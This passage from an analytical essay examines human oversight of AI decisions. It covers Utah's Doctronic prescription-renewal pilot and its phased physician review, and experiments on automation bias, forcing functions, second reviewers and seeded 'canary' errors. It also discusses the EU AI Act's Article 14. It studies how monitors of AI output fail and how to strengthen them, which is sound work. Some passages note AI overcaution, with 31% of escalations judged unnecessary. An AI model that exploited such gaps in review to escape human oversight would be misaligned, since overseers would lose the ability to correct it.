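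These details can help a company recognise similar steps in its own scheme, but they aren't enough to estimate how likely the scheme is to fail. Suppose 1,000 companies halve their supervision and ten of them have a serious accident. All ten accident reports will describe reduced supervision, even if 1% of companies with full supervision also had a serious accident. To estimate the effect of reducing supervision, researchers would need to know about the 990 companies without an accident and about similar companies that kept full supervision.

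Even within Uber, it would be difficult to compare cars with one operator to cars with two. The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. It does not break down these incidents, or the miles driven, by number of operators. A single death is also too little data to estimate a rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about one-fortieth to 5.6 times the observed rate.

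Published cases can also be biased towards good outcomes. OpenAI chose to describe an episode in which it noticed a problem, responded and restored access. A company that restored access too early would have less reason to publish, and one that never noticed the problem would have nothing to report.

Uber could have kept a more informative record with little extra work. It recorded a spot-check only when managers found a violation, so the 18 operators they caught could have been 18 of 20 checked or 18 of 2,000. If managers had chosen operators at random and also logged the checks that found nothing, Uber could have estimated how common phone use was before anyone died.

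## A pilot with graded review: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah requires Doctronic, the company in the state's best-known AI pilot, to report every month whether or not anything has gone wrong, whereas Uber recorded its spot-checks only when it found a violation. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions, authorising a further supply of a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. Utah normally reserves this decision for licensed clinicians, but a 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive such rules for companies testing AI.

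Like the clothing shop, Doctronic is supposed to move from prior review to retrospective review and then to sampled review. In the latest public accounts, it is still at prior review, so the pilot can't yet show whether physicians notice rare errors at the later stages.

### The three phases

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite being titled a draft, and runs for 12 months. It lets the AI renew any of 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

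A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds Americans' prescription histories. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
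| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic also has to analyse escalated cases every quarter and the whole system's performance every year. The agreement describes the monthly review as "structured sampling" but doesn't specify how Doctronic should choose the cases. State officials have since said the sample will be random.

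In every phase, some cases go to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The AI must escalate a case if it finds conflicting information, if the case is too complex, or if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

These routes will catch some errors that sampling misses, but each has a gap. The AI escalates only if it detects a reason to, and a patient may not realise that her dizziness is a side effect. From phase two onwards, the pharmacist is the only professional certain to handle a renewal before the patient takes the medicine. The agreement doesn't provide for pharmacists to see the AI's interview, so they are more likely to spot a dangerous combination of medicines than a question the AI failed to ask.

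The physician who first prescribed the medicine may know the patient best, but Doctronic doesn't alert that physician to a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). It sends the renewal to Surescripts, where the physician's record system can find it, and leaves it to the patient to tell the physician. Doctronic also has a language model check every conversation, though the agreement sets no minimum share of errors that this check must catch.

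Some press accounts differ from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relies on a Politico story, says physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement lists nine classes, so that would be 2,250 prescriptions, but it requires prior review for 250 patients in total. Doctronic may have described a stricter plan to reporters than the one it signed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

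Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring. The list includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and spironolactone, for heart failure. Doctors usually order regular blood tests for both.

### What 250 patients can show

If the AI made no errors in 250 renewals, the zero-error formula would put an upper limit of 1.2% on its error rate. Phase one will probably test fewer renewals, because the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months. At that rate, 250 patients with one request each would produce about 180 recommended renewals, and the upper limit with no errors would be about 1.7%. Patients who renew several medicines would add to the total, but one patient's renewals are not fully independent tests.

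With 250 patients and 192 medicines, there are about 1.3 patients per medicine on average. If each patient requested one medicine at random, about 52 medicines would never be requested. Real patients request some medicines far more than others, which would leave even more untested. One correct renewal is also very weak evidence about a medicine, since it is consistent with an error rate of up to 95%.

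Doctronic doesn't need 192 separate gates, because much of what the AI does is the same for every medicine. It checks identity the same way each time, and the five statins on the list, which lower cholesterol, probably call for similar questions. But the list also includes flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms, and apixaban, which prevents blood clots. A hundred correct statin renewals would be little evidence of whether the AI can recognize when flecainide is dangerous.

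The scheme in the press reports would have been a reasonable compromise. With 250 clean renewals in each of the nine classes, the upper limit for each would be 1.2%, whereas with 250 in total, a class gets 28 on average and its limit is about 10%. Phase two adds many more cases, but a medicine that accounts for one renewal in 1,000 still has a 29% chance of not appearing among the first 1,250.

### No pass mark and no way back

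In phase one, the agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with the AI and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. The agreement calls all of these benchmarks but sets no number for any of them. As written, the case-review section ends each phase after a certain number of patients, regardless of how well the AI has done.

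The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) is stricter, saying that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two begins. It doesn't define the term, so nobody outside the state government can tell whether Doctronic has met the condition.

Unlike Dodge's inspection plan, the agreement also has no rule for returning to an earlier phase. Utah can end the agreement at any time for any reason and can impose further safeguards, so it could order a return to full review. But officials would first have to learn of a problem, and in phase three they would depend mostly on the sample, complaints and escalated cases.

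If physicians catch half of the errors in the cases they review, then with a 5% sample, an average of 40 errors will again have occurred by the time they notice one. With a 10% sample, the average is 20. Since the review is monthly, a patient with a 30-day supply may have taken all of it before anyone looks at her case.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. *Fierce Healthcare* calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The table applies the percentages to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

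| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second thought renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician thought renewal appropriate without more information | 22 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated the case and the physician thought this too cautious | 87 |

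The first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. The 97% figure favors the AI because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. If the second physician had reviewed every case and been as strict as the first, they would have questioned about 43 of the 655 renewals that the first approved, and both physicians would have approved only 85% of the AI's recommendations.

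On the same assumption, the two physicians would have agreed with each other in about 88% of these cases. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the Medical Licensing Board, which reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging for the AI, but it also means that physicians' judgments are a rather inconsistent standard for evaluating it.

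### Agreement and correctness

The published percentages are consistent with very different error rates. Suppose 12% of the AI's recommended renewals were inappropriate and each physician independently noticed half of those. The first physician would rightly question 6% of the recommendations and might needlessly question another 3%. The second would uphold about half of the justified objections and almost none of the others. The state would then report 91% and 97%, as it did. It would report about the same if only 3% of the renewals were inappropriate, both physicians noticed all of them, and the first needlessly questioned another 6%.

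Physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a medicine, the physician could agree with the AI and both would be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record, which would give the physician some independent evidence. The state's slides list better use of health records as one of its changes to the pilot.

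The reviewers worked for Doctronic, which benefits if they agree with its AI. High agreement is the company's best argument for moving to phases that require less of the reviewers' time. Even honest physicians could produce a misleading agreement rate, since they may share the company's view of when a renewal is appropriate. They also knew what the AI had recommended, and even very experienced radiologists did much worse when an AI's suggestion was wrong. Still, the physicians questioned 9% of the Doctronic AI's recommendations, so they weren't approving everything.

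Doctronic also rated the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk. The ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. They can't include errors that both the AI and the physician missed. According to the same page, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Because a physician had approved every renewal, this is much stronger evidence that the AI and physicians are safe together than that the AI is safe alone.

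Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a medicine. The 99.2% and the 91% measure somewhat different things, but the gap is a good reason to test an AI on a new medical task rather than rely on its record on another.

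The state has started an independent review. The state's slides call it both an evaluation and "third-party validation of reported data", which could be quite different exercises. Checking that Doctronic reported its percentages accurately would not address the problem of shared errors. A more useful review would have outside physicians decide the same cases with the patient's full record and without seeing the AI's verdict. It could also include seeded errors, which the agreement doesn't require in any phase.

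### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgment about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, although under the agreement the pilot's results were to be shared with the state medical board.

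The state refused the next day. It replied that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a physician was reviewing every decision, and that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care. It invited the Board to look at the data and help assess later proposals.

The state's reply reasonably answers the charge that patients were in immediate danger, but it answers the Board's main concern less well because its strongest safeguard ends with phase one. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, similarly warned in May that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board in June to press for strong safeguards.

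The Board may be comparing the AI with an ideal physician. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the AI's long list of questions might be an improvement. The pilot can't settle this because it has no comparison group to show how often ordinary renewals are inappropriate by the same standard. Agreement on renewals also doesn't address the Board's worry about outdated treatment, because a reviewer can correctly decide that a medicine is safe to continue without considering whether a better one now exists.

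The dispute has since calmed down. Zach Boyd, director of the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told *Fierce Healthcare* that the Office and the Board had formed a joint working group.

### Changes after the gate

Physicians thought 31% of the AI's escalations were overly cautious. State officials wrote that they welcomed this caution in a new system and were in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals.

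That might help patients, who would wait less often for an unnecessary appointment. But unless the AI also gets better at telling the two kinds of case apart, a change that stops some of the 87 overcautious escalations in the table will also stop some of the 193 justified ones. The retuned system would also differ from the one physicians had reviewed. The agreement includes plans for regular updates to the AI, but it doesn't restart the count of patients after an update.

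Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned of this kind of "scope creep" in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to *TechTarget*'s summary, she argues that a company may be able to change an accepted system significantly without facing the same scrutiny again. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, has already said he hopes to add medicines such as GLP-1 drugs, used for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe. The company excluded all injectable medicines from the pilot as a precaution, so the pilot would provide no evidence about injections.

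The agreement lets the state's director approve changes to the protocol in writing, so Utah could demand a new test when a change is proposed. It's unclear whether it would, since the agreement doesn't say which changes require one. So far the state has tightened the list of medicines. Its slides mention one removal, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) later reported two.

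Mello also told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear who would be liable for a harmful renewal, because courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI bears the responsibility that a signing physician normally would. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. But liability is a weaker incentive for careful review if neither the company nor its physicians know who would have to pay.

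### The position in December 2026

In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In August, *Fierce Healthcare* described the pilot as still in phase one. As of December 2026, neither Utah nor Doctronic appears to have announced phase two or published results beyond the first five months.

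The agreement's 12-month term ended on 24 October. It allowed one extension of up to a year, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before the term ended. There seems to be no public announcement of an extension, so it is unclear whether the pilot is still running on the original terms.

So far, the pilot has tested physicians only while they were questioning about one in eleven of the AI's recommendations. If the AI improves and physicians question only one in a hundred, they could catch a smaller share of its errors, and the existing data don't measure how much smaller.

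### Utah's newer pilots

Utah has since set stricter conditions for some other companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives numerical pass marks for Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic whose AI renews medicines such as antidepressants. On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more pilots. Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments, and August AI's system renews medicines for long-term conditions. Expect Fitness uses AI to plan pelvic-floor physiotherapy, and physiotherapists review the plans at first.

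| Pilot | Prior review | Retrospective review of every case | Sampled review | Condition for reducing review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No numerical pass mark |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | None reported |
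| August AI | All refills at first | In later phases | Not reported | Written approval from regulators |

Legion's AI passes the first gate if physicians disagree with it on at most four of the first 250 requests, and the second if they disagree on at most nine of the next 1,000. If physicians disagreed with it 2% of the time, it would have a 44% chance of passing the first gate but only about a 0.5% chance of passing the second. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both have failed the first gate.

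These thresholds are clear, but they could reward reviewers for deferring to the AI. Doctronic's figures suggest that two competent physicians agree only about 88% of the time. If so, even a faultless AI could hardly reach 98% agreement with reviewers who think for themselves, though it could easily do so with reviewers who defer to it. Physicians may well disagree less about stable psychiatric patients on common medicines, so the thresholds may be realistic. Before relying on them, the state should find out how often Legion's reviewers agree when they judge the same cases separately.

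Nolla's gate of 100 patients is smaller than Doctronic's, but its AI prescribes only eight medicines, all skin creams and gels. That averages 12.5 patients per medicine, almost ten times as many as in Doctronic's phase one. However, Nolla's AI has a harder task, because it judges the severity of acne from a face scan and chooses a new treatment. *HealthDay* reports that Nolla met the Medical Licensing Board before the state approved the pilot, and that a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews. This should reduce the company's influence over what counts as an error.

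August AI and Expect Fitness both need written approval before reducing human oversight, so reaching a certain number of patients isn't enough. This is safer than Doctronic's agreement as written, provided officials have better evidence than the company's own agreement rate. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that Utah is setting up a network of outside evaluators, and this network could supply that evidence.

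August AI will start with the lower-risk drugs on its list of about 148. This limits the harm from early mistakes, but its first record will cover only those drugs. If regulators treat that record as evidence about the riskier drugs, they will repeat the clothing shop's mistake with gift cards. They could avoid this by requiring a new period of prior review for each higher level of risk.

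## Tests of remedies, and what the rules require

Utah's agreements set how many cases physicians must read, but not what share of the errors they must catch. Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch a larger share. In some of the best-known tests, the AI was wrong in a quarter or a third of cases, so a remedy that was worth the effort there may not be worth it with an agent that errs once in 200 cases.

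### Training with real failures

*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, 2008) tested whether people behave differently after seeing a system fail than after only hearing that it can. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone learned that the aid could be wrong, but only some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid fail checked significantly more, though the training didn't eliminate complacency.

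The experiment had about a dozen people in each group, too few to usefully estimate how many more wrong diagnoses such training would stop. It also can't show how long the benefit lasts. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the alertness that followed a visible failure seemed to fade after a single correct task. If that result holds up, the refund clerk would need refreshers far more often than once a year.

Lectures are easier to run than staged failures but seem less effective. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, instruction about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Omission errors are the main risk for a clerk who relies on the agent to flag doubtful refunds.

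Staged failures take staff time, and somebody has to collect or invent convincing ones. Practising on them may also make people reject good output. A clerk who has practised on wrong amounts may check more carefully in general, but she won't know the gift-card rule unless somebody teaches it to her.

### Accountability for accuracy

In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Accountability and automation bias*, which used the same kind of simulated flight as their earlier work. They told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

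In signal detection terms, accountability could work by making a miss worse for the reviewer, which lowers her threshold for objecting. She would then catch more errors but also question more correct refunds, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a query costs the shop. Accountability might also make her look more closely, which would raise d' and let her catch more errors without the extra false alarms.

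At the sampled stage, the clerk's manager rarely learns about her misses. He does see her speed and the complaints from customers whose refunds she delayed, so she may end up accountable for those. Uber gave its operator a performance award before anyone had watched her video. To hold the clerk accountable for accuracy, a shop has to measure it by having someone re-examine a few of her decisions or by planting errors.

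### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the agent's answer has something to compare it with. Psychologists call a step like this, which makes people think before they can go on, a cognitive forcing function. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these functions on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Depending on the design, participants decided first and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

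| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a 30-second wait.

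The forcing designs did much better when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that people using these designs got about 67% of those questions correct, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. This gap could easily be due to chance. If it is real, and all mistakes are equally bad, forcing improves results overall only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. Even a small loss when the AI is right matters if that is 99% of cases, so this remedy is best suited to work where a missed error is much worse than a needless objection.

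Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do worst with the designs they liked best. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, but this depends on the measure. Only those people improved significantly at choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, while those who enjoy demanding thought and those who don't improved by a similar amount at spotting the ingredient.

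A later pair of experiments isolated the effect of judging a case before, rather than after, seeing an AI's assessment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI gave assessments that fitted the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. In the third case, 66% of people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

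The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could keep or change their own verdict. Only 43% of their verdicts were right afterwards, against 34% in the group that saw the AI's assessment first, and the difference was not statistically significant. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right abandoned their answer. Few adopted the AI's verdict, and several must have switched to "medium". A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, again found that people judged better before they saw a wrong assessment. When the testimony pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's answer put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had.

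So deciding first may be useful mainly because it produces the clerk's own first decision. If she can revise it after reading the agent's reasons, much of the benefit can disappear. The shop could record her first decision and send any disagreement with the agent to someone else. This also has a drawback, because the AI helped people when it was right. In the two cases where it agreed with the testimony, 63% of people who saw the AI's output first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone.

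Other tests have had mixed results. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In an experiment in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people decided first and then read an argument that the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who had made no first decision. The explanations may have been more persuasive because they addressed each person's own answer, and a language model can write such explanations for every case.

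When an agent proposes a long plan, a reviewer who had to decide everything first would end up doing the work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a lighter version with 214 people doing writing tasks. Before judging the AI's draft, some answered short questions about the assumptions in its plan, some about how the result would change if a step were different, and some about both. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't increase mental effort, although users thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds was no improvement. If somebody had thought to ask of the refund agent's plan, "How does this plan assume the customer paid?", the question might have exposed the problem with gift cards.

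If the clerk reads every refund, deciding before she sees the agent's decision means doing the agent's whole job again. Sampled review takes much less work. If she judges one refund in twenty this way, she also produces the independent verdicts that the shop needs to separate the agent's error rate from her own catch rate.

### A second reviewer

Two clerks who work independently should catch more errors than one if either can stop a refund. But each may check less because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. If each clerk's catch rate fell from 50% to 29%, the pair would catch no more errors than one clerk working alone.

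In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, pairs sharing a cockpit were as likely as students working alone to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

In 2023 Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch reported a more direct measurement in *Lean back or lean in?* They had 42 people search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected, with its finds marked. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while people working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched about as much of each board and spent about as long on it, so activity logs wouldn't have revealed the difference. The people working after the robot apparently looked but took in less.

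Suppose two human inspectors became less vigilant by the same amount, so that each caught 66% of defects instead of 84%. If they still missed defects independently of each other, together they would catch 88%. That is four percentage points more than one inspector working alone, whereas the gain would be 13 points if neither loafed.

A second opinion can also be advice to one person who still makes the decision. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in three randomised experiments, reported in *Does More Advice Help?*. When people always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected more correct ones. The effects were the same whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask for a peer's opinion, over-reliance fell in some cases without the extra rejections. However, the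 clerk would have to suspect a problem before asking, and the mistaken gift-card refund looks like any other refund.

To limit loafing, the shop could keep each clerk from knowing which refunds the other will read, and record their verdicts separately. It could then compare their verdicts on the refunds both had read, which would also show how often competent clerks disagree.

### Seeded errors

Airports routinely use seeded errors. Threat image projection is software that inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. It then notifies the screener either that the threat she flagged was artificial or that she missed one. This lets the airport measure how well screeners detect threats, and gives them practice with threats they might otherwise never see.

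For the refund clerk, suppose the shop plants 40 wrong refunds among 1,000 real ones and she stops 28 of them. Her catch rate is 28/40, or 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. Suppose she also finds five errors among the real refunds, an observed rate of 0.5%. Dividing by the catch rate gives

0.5% ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.7%.

The agent probably made about seven errors in the 1,000, and she missed two. The table shows how the estimate depends on the catch rate.

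| Catch rate on real errors | Error rate implied by an observed 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 82% (top of the interval) | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.7% |
| 55% (bottom of the interval) | 0.9% |
| 35% (real errors half as easy to catch) | 1.4% |

The first three rows allow only for the limited number of planted errors. The number of real errors, five, is also small, and chance alone would put the observed rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. To narrow that range, the shop would have to read more real refunds, since planting more errors wouldn't help.

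The last row shows a bias that planting more errors doesn't remove. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the shop overestimates the share of errors the clerk catches and underestimates the agent's error rate by the same factor. This is likely, because people plant mistakes they already know about. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, even though screeners there were used to projected threats. Some investigators hid items on their bodies, which luggage X-rays don't check, so the result doesn't measure baggage screening. But a good score on projected threats would be a poor guide to how well screeners catch such attempts. The shop can reduce this bias by reusing real errors that earlier reviewers missed, such as the first mistaken gift-card refunds, and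 by asking someone other than the clerk's manager to invent new ones.

Seeds also raise the catch rate while they are in use, because they make errors more common. Forty seeds in 1,040 refunds raise prevalence from 0.7% to about 4.5%. An ideal reviewer who weighs misses and false alarms equally, and who catches 70% of errors at 4.5% prevalence, would catch about 46% once the seeds stopped and prevalence fell back to 0.7%.

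If the seeding never stops, the same effect becomes a benefit because she also catches more real errors, about five of the seven in this example instead of three. But she also raises about six false alarms per 1,000 refunds instead of one, and has 40 extra cases to read.

Experiments on visual search support this use of seeds. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported, in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, that several attempts to make people miss fewer rare targets had failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Observers kept the better threshold when they returned to rare targets without feedback. The shop could therefore try ten minutes of practice refunds each morning, half of them wrong, while leaving the live queue unchanged. Nobody appears to have tested this on people reviewing AI agents.

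Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose extending the use of seeded errors to AI agents, and call these errors "canaries". A developer or employer would plant known errors in the agent's output, and missing one could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining for the human reviewer. The paper also suggests canaries that test the agent itself, such as asking it to summarise a deleted file to see whether it admits that it can't.

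A single missed canary would be a poor trigger for retraining, because a good reviewer who catches 70% of errors still misses three canaries in ten and would be sent for retraining repeatedly. If the shop waited until a clerk had missed at least six of her last ten canaries, it would flag that reviewer about 5% of the time and a clerk whose catch rate had fallen to 30% about 85% of the time. At one canary a day, though, the shop would need two working weeks to collect ten results.

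The shop must also make sure a missed canary does no harm, so the payment system has to recognise a planted refund even though the clerk can't. Anthropic did this in its experiment by changing only the text of the permission prompt. If clerks learn to recognise the canaries, perhaps because the customer names repeat, the score measures that skill instead.

### Proposals that nobody has tested on agent reviewers

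*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on research from aviation, medicine and other fields but includes no experiment. Besides canaries, it recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI to preserve reviewers' skills. It also recommends choosing approvers who don't benefit from approving. This would have applied to Doctronic, whose own physicians judged its AI.

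Some of these remedies conflict with other evidence. Rotation may keep people alert, but it also moves experienced reviewers off the task, and in *Looks Fine to Me* the most knowledgeable programmers fixed more of the silent defects than the others did. A shop could keep its clerks' knowledge of the policy fresh by rotating them between reviewing refunds and deciding refunds by hand.

The paper also proposes monitoring the reviewers. An employer could track whether review times fall while approvals stay constant, or whether a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, clerks who know the shop counts the order records they open can open all of them without reading any.

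Audits of long approval runs have a different weakness, which is that careful reviewers also produce long runs. A clerk who objects to 0.5% of refunds has about a 22% chance of approving 300 in a row, even if she reads every one carefully. It is therefore reasonable to have someone else re-read a few of her cases after a long run, but the run isn't evidence that she has stopped reading.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, suggests requiring the agent to record, with each consequential choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. For the refund, it might write "Refunding to the bank card because the customer paid by card; a gift-card purchase would go back to a gift card." The clerk can compare that with the original payment in seconds. An agent can invent such a condition, but the clerk's check may expose it, whereas a bare "refund approved" gives her nothing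 to check. Lumbroso offers examples from his own projects, which he says aren't controlled evidence. The idea fits five studies with 731 participants cited by *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

All of these remedies are meant to keep a person effective, whereas automated approval of the kind Anthropic uses in Claude Code takes most decisions away from that person.

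### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those used for hiring, credit scoring and identifying people from their faces, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. A refund agent and most coding agents would probably not count.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee them must be enabled, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system. They must also be enabled to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias.

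Awareness alone is weak protection. Skitka's students knew that their aid could give wrong instructions, but they still followed 65% of the wrong ones. The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure the catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can. A strict regulator could still read "effectively" as a demand for evidence, and seeded errors would be an obvious way to provide it.

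Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks are important because a second checker easily relies on the first. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although these are among the uses where a false match could do the most damage.

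These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them a week before that date, as the National Law Review reported in July in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. So there is no record yet of how regulators enforce Article 14.

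### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He argued that requiring a human therefore gives false reassurance, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm.

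Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a system that fits his concern. It rates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend, and officials can confirm or change the rating. They reportedly disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of prisoners rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. The 18% doesn't prove that officials should have overruled RisCanvi more often, since that rate could still be well above the average for all prisoners. But an agency that cited the officials' sign-off as proof of accuracy would be giving that sign-off far too much weight.

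Human discretion can also introduce errors. Lumbroso discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from identical risk scores in ways that varied by race. The rules didn't require judges to record their reasons in a form others could assess, and researchers found the pattern only when they analysed the decisions together.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the rules are meant to secure a person's authority to intervene as well as to catch errors. A reviewer who learns of a mistake from a complaint, a colleague or a news report can correct it only if the system lets her reverse the decision and her employer doesn't punish her for doing so. If the officers' account of Lavender is accurate, a protected right to refuse might have helped them more than paying closer attention.

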